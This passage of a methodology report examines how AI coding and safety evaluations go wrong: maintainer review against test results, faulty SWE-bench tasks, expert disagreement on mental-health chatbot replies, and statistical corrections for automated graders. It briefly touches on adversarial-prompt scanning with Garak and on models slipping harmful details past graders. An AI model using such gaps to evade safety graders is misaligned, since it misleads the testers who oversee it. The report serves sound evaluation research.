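Without the adjustment, the gap would look almost 11 points wider. These averages imply that maintainers rejected about 61% of the AI changes that passed the tests, or 42% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted result as roughly half.

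The adjustment is less exact than it looks. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error leave this out. The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept a share a of good changes and a share b of bad ones, and a share g of all the changes is good, then

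acceptance rate = ag + b(1 − g), so g = (acceptance rate − b)/(a − b).

METR's method assumes that maintainers reject some good changes but never accept bad ones. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, so the method implies that about 58% of those changes were good. If maintainers instead accept one in ten bad changes, only about half were good.

Safety testers could use the same method by mixing answers already known to be harmless into the answers an expert reviews. If the expert passes 80% of the harmless answers and 75% of a model's answers, the model's adjusted pass rate is 94% (75/80), and most of the expert's flags reflect strictness rather than a problem with the model. The harmless answers would have to resemble the model's in subject and style, or the expert might treat them differently.

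### Broken code and untidy code

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the change didn't solve the problem or had bugs.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** the change solved the problem but damaged another part of the program.
- **Code quality:** the change worked but was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Other:** the maintainer gave no documented reason.

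The first two are failures of function, which the tests should have caught, and benchmark designers can fix such gaps by writing better tests. Complaints about quality are different, because the tests weren't designed to measure it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, test scores clearly improved, but the share of changes that maintainers accepted barely rose. Many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

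Some of the rejected changes were nearly ready. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and gave the human changes an average of 90%. When METR counted changes rated above 80% as successes, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. Small faults therefore explain less than half of the disagreement.

Which faults matter depends on what the tester wants to know. A maintainer's complaint about style shouldn't lower the estimated risk that a model can write a working cyberattack, because a working attack is just as dangerous if its code is ugly. Maintainability matters a lot when testers are estimating how much of an AI company's own programming the model could take over. Testers should therefore record why an expert disagrees with an automated result before deciding how much weight to give the disagreement.

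### An earlier study and METR's cautions

METR had found a similar gap in a smaller study in August 2025. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood.

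Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one didn't work properly. Missing tests, poor documentation and formatting problems were about as common in the changes that had passed as in those that had failed, so the test results were little guide to these aspects of quality. However, zero acceptances out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%, so it doesn't contradict the higher rate in the later study. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, compared with the 1.3 hours on average that the original developers had taken to complete the tasks.

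That repair time is relevant to METR's main caution about the 2026 study, which is that the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would have fixed many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

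The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so a strict reviewer could have produced much of the difference. METR saw signs that the gap was growing over time, but the signs were much weaker when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

### Tests that reject correct code

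Automated tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the task description.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a model could solve the problem and still fail because it had chosen another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

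The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. Even if all the others are sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated a rate of 5% to 10%. When OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, three engineers reviewed each candidate task to remove such faults, but these tasks still got through.

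OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because some tests were faulty and because models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training (contamination). The two problems can compound each other. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that can only work out a correct solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

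These faults also affect METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on the 31 failing changes and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only one of 27 tasks. But METR hadn't chosen those changes at random, and a sample that small is compatible with a wrongful rejection rate of up to about 19%. At that rate, the adjusted gap would fall to around 12 points, half the gap METR reports.

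OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming their own view before seeing the software's analysis, and judged 249 to be broken.

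The engineers were especially likely to notice tests that checked too little to catch incomplete solutions. This was the most common complaint in the engineers' reviews for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' reviews. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed.

### Maintainers' standards in an automated grader

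Another response is to ask maintainers for their standards in advance and build those into the grader. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this for its benchmark FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped create 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The total was more than 6,000 hours of expert work before any model was tested.

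The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and less serious points such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, so good style can't make up for code that doesn't work. Any other solution gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. The same approach worked in the studies of clinical judgment, where experts chose what to look for and a fixed rule combined the ratings.

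Several of the checks address faults that METR and OpenAI found. Software runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code. They must fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the problem. Another check limits which files the model may change and by how much. An AI model adapts the tests to the solution before they run, so that the solution isn't rejected over an unexpected name. AI is also used to judge style against written instructions.

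Task authors also tested their own criteria by writing bad solutions to see whether any would pass, and valid but unusual ones to see whether any would fail. Safety testers could do the same with a grader's rubric by writing a harmful answer that meets it and a harmless one that doesn't.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new version therefore separates strong and weak models more clearly. The tasks changed along with the criteria, however, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from stricter standards.

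In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project accepted. Reviewers often found that the accepted code missed unusual cases, and an AI agent found a security hole in one project's accepted code. METR's adjustment treats past acceptance as proof of quality, and these findings are another reason not to do so.

The automated version encodes much of what the maintainers know and applies it the same way to every model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that each result is an average over five runs, which would be expensive with live reviewers. But the grader can catch only the kinds of fault its designers anticipated, whereas a maintainer might object to something no model had done before. The criteria also reflect one team's preferences at one moment, and some of those are debatable. In one task, a blocker rejects code that behaves exactly as requested, because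 it relies on an assumption that a later change to the program could break.

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to find the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in public benchmarks. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode cuts errors by 81%, but they describe this figure in two different ways. In one place it is the reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another it is the reduction in all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks. A more convincing check would be to repeat METR's study with solutions that had passed every blocker, mixed with human-written ones. The reviewers would be maintainers who had not written the criteria, and any new reason they gave for rejecting a solution could become another criterion.

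## Safety experts who disagree with one another

The maintainers in METR's study were sometimes inconsistent, but they could at least apply their project's existing standards. Psychiatrists who rate a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user have no agreed standard for what it should contain. If they disagree, testers need to know why before they can decide how far to trust the ratings.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

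In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues measured how well psychiatrists agree about AI replies to messages about mental health. The team, mostly at Stanford University, wrote messages from imaginary users whose problems ranged from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 replies. They had all trained in the United States but differed in specialty, approach and the patients they treated. They scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, two about possible harm and six about quality, using written descriptions of every level. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes practising on examples and discussing their differences. They then worked separately, without knowing which model had written each reply.

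### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement is luck. If two experts each flag 10% of replies at random, they will agree on 82%, mostly because both pass nearly everything. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two experts agreed on 91% of the replies, their kappa would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

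For ratings on a scale, Jafari and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or from error. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent. The last column of the table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement about each reply with the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement worse than chance.

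| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| All eight factors pooled | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

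Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more reliable. If one rater has an ICC of r, the average of k raters has an ICC of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). At the pooled value of 0.27, testers would need nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75. For boundaries they would need 32, and even then they would only have a reliable measure of the average opinion.

The ICC also falls when the replies are very similar, because there are fewer real differences to detect. This may have lowered the figures for harm. One psychiatrist's harm ratings averaged above 4.7, where the top score of 5 means no foreseeable harm.

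The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' ratings tended, if anything, to rise and fall together. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha for the same factor to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but a constant gap in strictness explains both numbers. If one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4, they differ by two points every time, whereas two ratings drawn at random from the full set would be identical half the time. Alpha is then close to −1, even though neither rater ever reverses the other's ranking. This matters to a tester comparing two models, because raters who differ in strictness can still agree on which model is better.

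High agreement doesn't show that ratings are right, either. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four AI graders judged how chatbots handled users at risk of suicide. Each grader was very consistent over five runs, with reliability between 0.92 and 0.98, and agreement among the four was 0.78. Yet in the most common disagreement between GPT-4o and the clinicians, the clinician chose "Best Practice" and GPT-4o chose "High Potential for Harm".

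### Where the psychiatrists differed most

The psychiatrists disagreed about every kind of reply, and somewhat more about the most dangerous kinds. Jafari and colleagues calculated how far the ratings of each reply were from that reply's average. The typical distance was 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for those that might support self-harm, and 0.46 for those about ADHD. The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is small on a five-point scale.

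The largest gap between individuals was over boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explains what an AI can't do and when to seek professional help. One psychiatrist's scores averaged 3.8 and another's 2.1. The stricter one gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 and explained in an interview that a reply earned a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

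The rubric may have caused part of this dispute. A 4 requires both a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed, so a reply with only the recommendation doesn't fit any level well. Testers could instead ask separately whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the tester would know that this was what they disagreed about.

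In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different priorities. One's first concern was whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third emphasised culture and how little information an AI has about its user. Jafari and colleagues describe this psychiatrist as the strictest and as seeing the most potential for harm. The second claim appears to be a misreading of their own scale, on which a high harm score means little harm. The same psychiatrist judged the replies' quality most harshly but saw the least danger in them.

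### The case against averaging

Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of such ratings doesn't represent any expert's judgment. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* quotes Jafari as saying, "You end up steering your model toward no one's ideal at all." The researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, so a larger panel might not reach a consensus. They don't expect longer discussions to help either, because experts might converge only under group pressure and there may be no correct answer to find.

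An average can hide what a tester most needs to know. Suppose three psychiatrists rate the severity of harm as 4, 4 and 2 for one reply and 3, 3 and 4 for another. Both average 3.3, but a 2 means a major clinical decline is possible, and only the first reply received one. In a real case from *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (2024), three experts scored GPT-3.5 from 1 to 10 on how consistently it responded in critical situations, and their averages were 7.2, 5.0 and 1.6. The overall mean of 4.6 is close to the middle expert's average but hides that another expert thought the chatbot had failed almost completely.

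Still, the study doesn't justify abandoning averages entirely. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves, and averaging reduces that kind of inconsistency. The interviews can't show how consistent the psychiatrists were, because people can explain their principles coherently and still apply them unevenly. Testers also have to decide whether a reply passes, and they can follow the average, the majority or the strictest expert. Each option is a policy, and Jafari and colleagues' best point is that developers often adopt the average without noticing that they have made a choice.

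### A benchmark built from clearer cases

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for cases on which experts would agree for *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether an AI model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in two pairs and revised their scores.

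Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, members of the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement was higher only when the researcher reported strong confidence, at 59% before the discussions and 68% after. Each of those two figures is based on about 70 comparisons, so the increase could be due to chance.

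Baig and colleagues therefore selected the clearer cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart, and they used that researcher's preference as the reference standard. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

To estimate how well other experts would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the reference standard. For each proposal in a pair, they drew one of these scores at random and counted the proposal with the higher score as the experts' choice. Excluding ties, this choice matched the reference standard in 77% of cases, based on 85 of the 92 pairs. They think this estimate is slightly low because the two scores often came from different people, who may use the scale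 differently. When they used only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered just 50 pairs.

The 77% measures agreement and is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.54. It doesn't show that the experts picked better research, because nobody carried out the proposals. The selection also removed most of the close calls. A research manager choosing between two decent proposals faces the kind of decision on which these experts agreed about half the time, and a model's TASTE score is weak evidence of how it would handle that decision.

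The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Researchers and models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, so part of their apparent lack of judgment came from applying a different standard.

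Critics object that the researchers and the models both judged the proposals too quickly. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the models wrote fairly little reasoning and couldn't search the web or discuss the proposals with anyone. Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to think briefly, so more effort can matter. No other model did clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best at general agent tasks. The lowest score was about 41%, which could still be bad luck with only 92 pairs. A model that reliably scored below chance would have to be detecting something about the proposals and choosing the opposite of what the researchers preferred.

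Testers can avoid expert disagreement when they can measure results, because they don't need experts to set the standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared series of experiments that AI models and 24 human experts designed for eight AI research problems, scoring them by how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. This result doesn't contradict TASTE, since designing the next experiment is a different skill from choosing a research direction.

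### Scoring against a noisy standard

Suppose a grader is right about 95% of transcripts and a tester checks it against one expert who is right about 85%. If they make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%.

The grader looks much less accurate than it is, and even a perfect grader would score only 85%. If the tester used the majority verdict of three such experts whose errors were also independent of one another, the labels would be right 94% of the time and the same grader would score about 90%. Shared mistakes make a grader look more accurate than it is, and one that copied all of the single expert's errors would score 100%.

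The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for scores on TASTE. If one proposal in each pair is better, and two equally accurate researchers with independent errors agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect model would then score 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, correcting for noise in the labels widens the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers from 17 points to about 23.

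### Three sources of disagreement

Experts can disagree because one has made a mistake, or because they have different information or different standards of what is safe or good. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had an AI model sort the reasons for disagreement. The table groups those reasons by source, though some could fit more than one group. The remaining 19% of disagreements had other causes.

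| Source | Reasons in the TASTE discussions | Share | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and inconsistency | Misreading a proposal (17%), confusing text (6%) | 23% | More independent ratings |
| Different information | Not knowing earlier research (9%), different expectations about what would work (23%) | 32% | Sharing evidence after recording first verdicts |
| Different standards | Weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently (21%), unclear how far a proposal should answer its question (5%) | 26% | Reporting the spread or stating a policy choice |

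Testers can measure how often experts slip by having them rate some of the same cases again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier ratings. If an expert's ratings often change, more independent ratings will help, because two people are unlikely to slip on the same case.

Experts who have different information should share it, but only after each has recorded a verdict, just as an expert should record a verdict before seeing a grader's score. Sometimes no expert has the information they need. One of the Stanford psychiatrists pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Testers could prevent that disagreement by describing the user.

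Any disagreement that remains after both steps is probably about standards, or about predictions that nobody can yet check. More ratings won't resolve it, and an arbitrator like those in breast screening would only decide whose standard to apply. Testers can report how the experts split, for example that two of three psychiatrists would pass a reply and the third considers it dangerous. Jafari and colleagues would also treat strong disagreement as a reason for a chatbot to behave more cautiously or for a person to review the case.

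Alternatively, the developer can choose a standard and publish it, such as a rule that every reply to a suicidal user must say it comes from an AI and give the number of a crisis line. Testers can then check experts' and graders' judgments against the rule, and people who dislike the rule can argue for changing it. Jafari and colleagues warn that strict disclaimers may drive away people who have no other support, while looser ones may lead users to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. The operator of a crisis service can choose a standard that suits its callers, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

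## Correcting an automated safety grader with expert labels

Once experts can apply a standard consistently, testers can use a few hundred expert labels to correct an automated grader's score for thousands of outputs. The uncorrected score can depend heavily on the choice of grader, as a March 2026 study of Garak showed. Garak is an open-source vulnerability scanner that sends a model adversarial prompts and reports the share that succeed. Most of its built-in graders look for fixed words or patterns, such as common refusal phrases.

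In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of Garak's test categories on three models and collected about 23,000 answers. They then had a second grader, the language model Grok-4.1, score the same answers. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six of those.

The researchers used a third AI model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier to judge which grader was better. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own graders matched the verifier 72% of the time, and Grok matched it 89%. Garak's graders still did better in four categories, so replacing all of them would have made some results worse.

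Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the grader. They calculated this limit by taking the share of answers in each category on which Grok and the verifier disagreed, and adding it to and subtracting it from the category's success rate. The rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went the same way. For example, if a grader makes 15 false flags and 15 misses in 100 answers, 30 of its verdicts are wrong but its overall success rate is still correct.

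The direction of a grader's errors therefore matters as much as their number. One of the researchers labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. The verifier made 10 false flags and 4 misses, so it overstated the success rate in that sample by 3 percentage points. The researchers used the 93% agreement as evidence that the verifier was reliable. They could also have used the labels to correct the measured success rate by subtracting 3 points.

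### Subtracting the average error

Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. Experts label a random sample of the outputs that the grader has scored. Each false flag counts as +1, each miss as −1 and each correct verdict as 0, and the average of these numbers is the grader's average error. Then

corrected rate = grader's flag rate − grader's average error in the sample.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs. Experts label a random sample of 200 and find 18 violations, or 9%. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate typically differs from the true rate by chance, is 2.0 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 5% and 13%.

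Grader A flags 13% of the outputs, both in the sample and in the rest. In the sample it makes 12 false flags and 4 misses, so its average error is (12 − 4)/200, or 4 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 13 − 4 = 9%. Grader B flags 10% of the outputs and makes 3 false flags and 1 miss. Its average error is 1 percentage point, and the corrected rate is also 9%.

The two results differ in precision. If e is the share of wrong verdicts in the sample, b the average error and p the flag rate, then

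standard error² = (e − b²)/200 + p(1 − p)/9,800.

The second term is tiny because the grader has scored so many outputs. For grader A, the first term is (0.08 − 0.0016)/200, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points, no better than using the experts' labels alone. For grader B, the standard error is 1.0 points. Without the grader, the tester would need about four times as many expert labels to match that.

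Grader A agrees with the experts on 92% of the sample, but it makes 16 mistakes, almost as many as the sample's 18 violations. Estimating its average error is therefore about as hard as estimating the violation rate directly. When violations are uncommon, this form of the correction helps only if the grader makes clearly fewer mistakes than there are violations.

### Giving a poor grader less weight

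A tester can do better with grader A by giving it a weight, w:

corrected rate = experts' rate in the sample + w × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the sample).

Setting w = 1 gives the correction described above, while w = 0 ignores the grader and uses only the experts' labels. If the grader flags a larger share of the remaining outputs than of the sample, the sample probably contained too few violations by chance. The weight w sets how far to adjust for that.

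*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight for yes-or-no verdicts. When experts label only a small part of the outputs, this weight is roughly the violation rate among flagged outputs minus the rate among passed ones. In the sample, 14 of the 26 outputs grader A flagged are violations (54%), as are 4 of the 174 it passed (2%), so its weight is about 0.5. Grader B's is about 0.8. A grader that flags at random has a weight of zero, because the outputs it flags are no more likely to be violations than the ones it passes.

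If grader A had flagged 15% of the remaining outputs instead of 13%, the estimate would rise from 9% to 11% with full weight, but only to 10% with a weight of 0.5. The smaller change makes sense because only about half of A's flags are correct.

With the best weights, the standard error is 1.6 points for grader A and stays at 1.0 for grader B. By a formula in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), grader A adds as much precision as about 110 extra expert labels, and grader B as much as about 660. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between grader and experts, and advises against using a grader below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.37 for grader A and 0.78 for grader B.

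Running the grader on more outputs soon stops helping, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small labelled sample. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human labels with Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on the quality of search results. This reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human labels alone. Having the model grade 60,000 searches instead of 3,000 made almost no further difference.

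### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Rogan and Gladen published an older correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the fact that flags come from two sources, real violations that the grader catches and harmless outputs that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

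true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the labelled sample, grader A catches 14 of 18 violations, a sensitivity of 77.8%, and passes 170 of 182 harmless outputs, a specificity of 93.4%. The formula gives 0.064/0.712, or 9%, the same estimate as before. The standard errors are different:

| Method | Standard error, grader A | Standard error, grader B |
|---|---|---|
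| Experts' 200 labels alone | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |

With grader A, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the experts' labels alone. Dividing by 0.712 magnifies chance errors in the numerator, and the magnification grows without limit as the grader gets closer to random guessing. Chen and colleagues prove that when the labelled outputs are a random sample, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen in large samples. When they tried the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, the 90% intervals for how often people preferred one chatbot were 27 to 30 points wide with the best weight and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

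Rogan-Gladen is preferable to prediction-powered inference when the labelled set deliberately contains a larger share of violations than the outputs under test. Testers often build such sets to study a grader's mistakes. Suppose experts have labelled 100 violations and 100 harmless outputs, and grader A misses 22 of the violations and flags 7 of the harmless outputs. It underestimates the violation rate in this set by 7.5 points, so prediction-powered inference would raise its 13% flag rate on the outputs under test to 20.5%, which is far too high. Rogan-Gladen corrects the flag rate using only the grader's sensitivity of 78% and specificity of 93%, and gives 8.5%.

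*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula stays unbiased in this situation if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, which is a demanding condition. If the tester filled the labelled set with blatant violations, the grader will miss a larger share of the subtler violations in a real test, and the formula will underestimate the violation rate.

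The formula is also a poor choice for rare harms. Lee and colleagues calculate when it beats having the same experts label the same number of random outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 93% when 9% of outputs are violations, and 99% when 1% are.

Many graders fall short of that. *SARSteer* (2025) had people label 500 answers from models that take spoken input, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because the topic sounded dangerous. At those error rates, if a model gave unsafe answers 5% of the time, the grader would flag about 18% of its answers.

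### Which outputs the experts should label

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and the software released with the paper reports no statistics for fewer than 15. A safety tester will usually need more. If 1% of outputs are violations, a random sample of 30 contains none about three-quarters of the time.

A small sample can also make the grader look perfect. If the grader matches the experts on all 30 outputs in a sample, the average error and its estimated uncertainty are both zero, even though the true share of wrong verdicts could be nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up cases to the sample, one false flag and one miss, so that the estimated uncertainty is above zero.

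If experts label only the outputs on which two graders disagree, to save time, the correction will be wrong unless testers reweight the results. Suppose grader A and a second grader disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 outputs. Experts label 100 of these and find that A made 50 false flags and 10 misses, so A overstates the flag rate in this sample by 40 points. Subtracting 40 points from A's overall flag rate of 13% gives an impossible rate of −27%.

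The experts also need to label some of the outputs on which the graders agree. If they label 100 of those 9,000 and find one false flag and one miss, the two errors cancel and the average error for that group is zero. Disputed outputs make up a tenth of the total, so the overall average error is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 0, or 4 points, and the corrected rate is 9%. The standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 when the experts labelled 200 outputs chosen from the whole set. Labelling extra disputed outputs can therefore improve the estimate, as long as each group is weighted by its share of the total.

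Rare harms are harder to measure. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are violations, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. With 200 random labels and full weight on the grader, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, fifteen times the true rate of 0.1%, and the corrected rate may well be negative. The best weight would be about 0.02, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the 200 labeled outputs, which would include no violations 82% of the time.

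If the experts find no violations in 200 random outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and reporting that upper limit is more honest than reporting a corrected rate. If they instead labeled every flagged output, they would not see the violations that the grader missed, and spot checks of the passed outputs seldom find those.

### A new model or a new grader

Developers test many models, so they want to measure a grader's errors once and reuse the result across models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses two models' answers to exam questions to show that this reuse can go badly wrong. Gemma 3's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The grader, Mistral Large, was moderately good at judging Qwen's answers but hardly better than chance at judging Gemma's.

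| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its 95% interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Prediction-powered inference picked the right model but overestimated that model's lead, and the method's interval also excluded the true difference. Fiedler therefore advises testers to report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and to make weaker claims when these are low or differ between models. In a safety test, a new model could change the grader's error rates by phrasing its refusals differently or hiding harmful details in a longer answer.

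Changing the grader takes less work, because the experts' labels describe the outputs and remain valid. The tester can run the new grader on the already labelled outputs and recalculate its average error. This is necessary even after a small change to the prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), changing the balance of accepted and rejected examples in a grader's prompt inflated its scores.

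Testers should not tune the grader on the same labels they use to correct its results. If they adjust the prompt until the grader agrees with the experts on those 200 outputs, it will make fewer mistakes on them than on other outputs, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives the result they want, and advises tuning the grader on a separate set of labels.

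### Labels that the grader has influenced

Both corrections assume the experts' labels are correct. If grader B's three false flags were real violations that the experts had overlooked, the sample would contain 21 violations instead of 18, or 10.5%. The corrected rate would still be 9%, and its standard error of 1.0 points would not reflect the mistake. When experts often disagree with one another, the same calculation estimates how often they would label an output a violation, which may differ from the true violation rate.

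The labels are even less useful if the experts saw the grader's verdicts first, since people tend to move toward an answer they have seen, as radiologists did with an AI's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this affects an evaluation. They recruited 410 online workers to tag quotations from community discussions with themes from a fixed list. The main set had 200 quotations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people tagged each quotation. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw a language model's suggested tags, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

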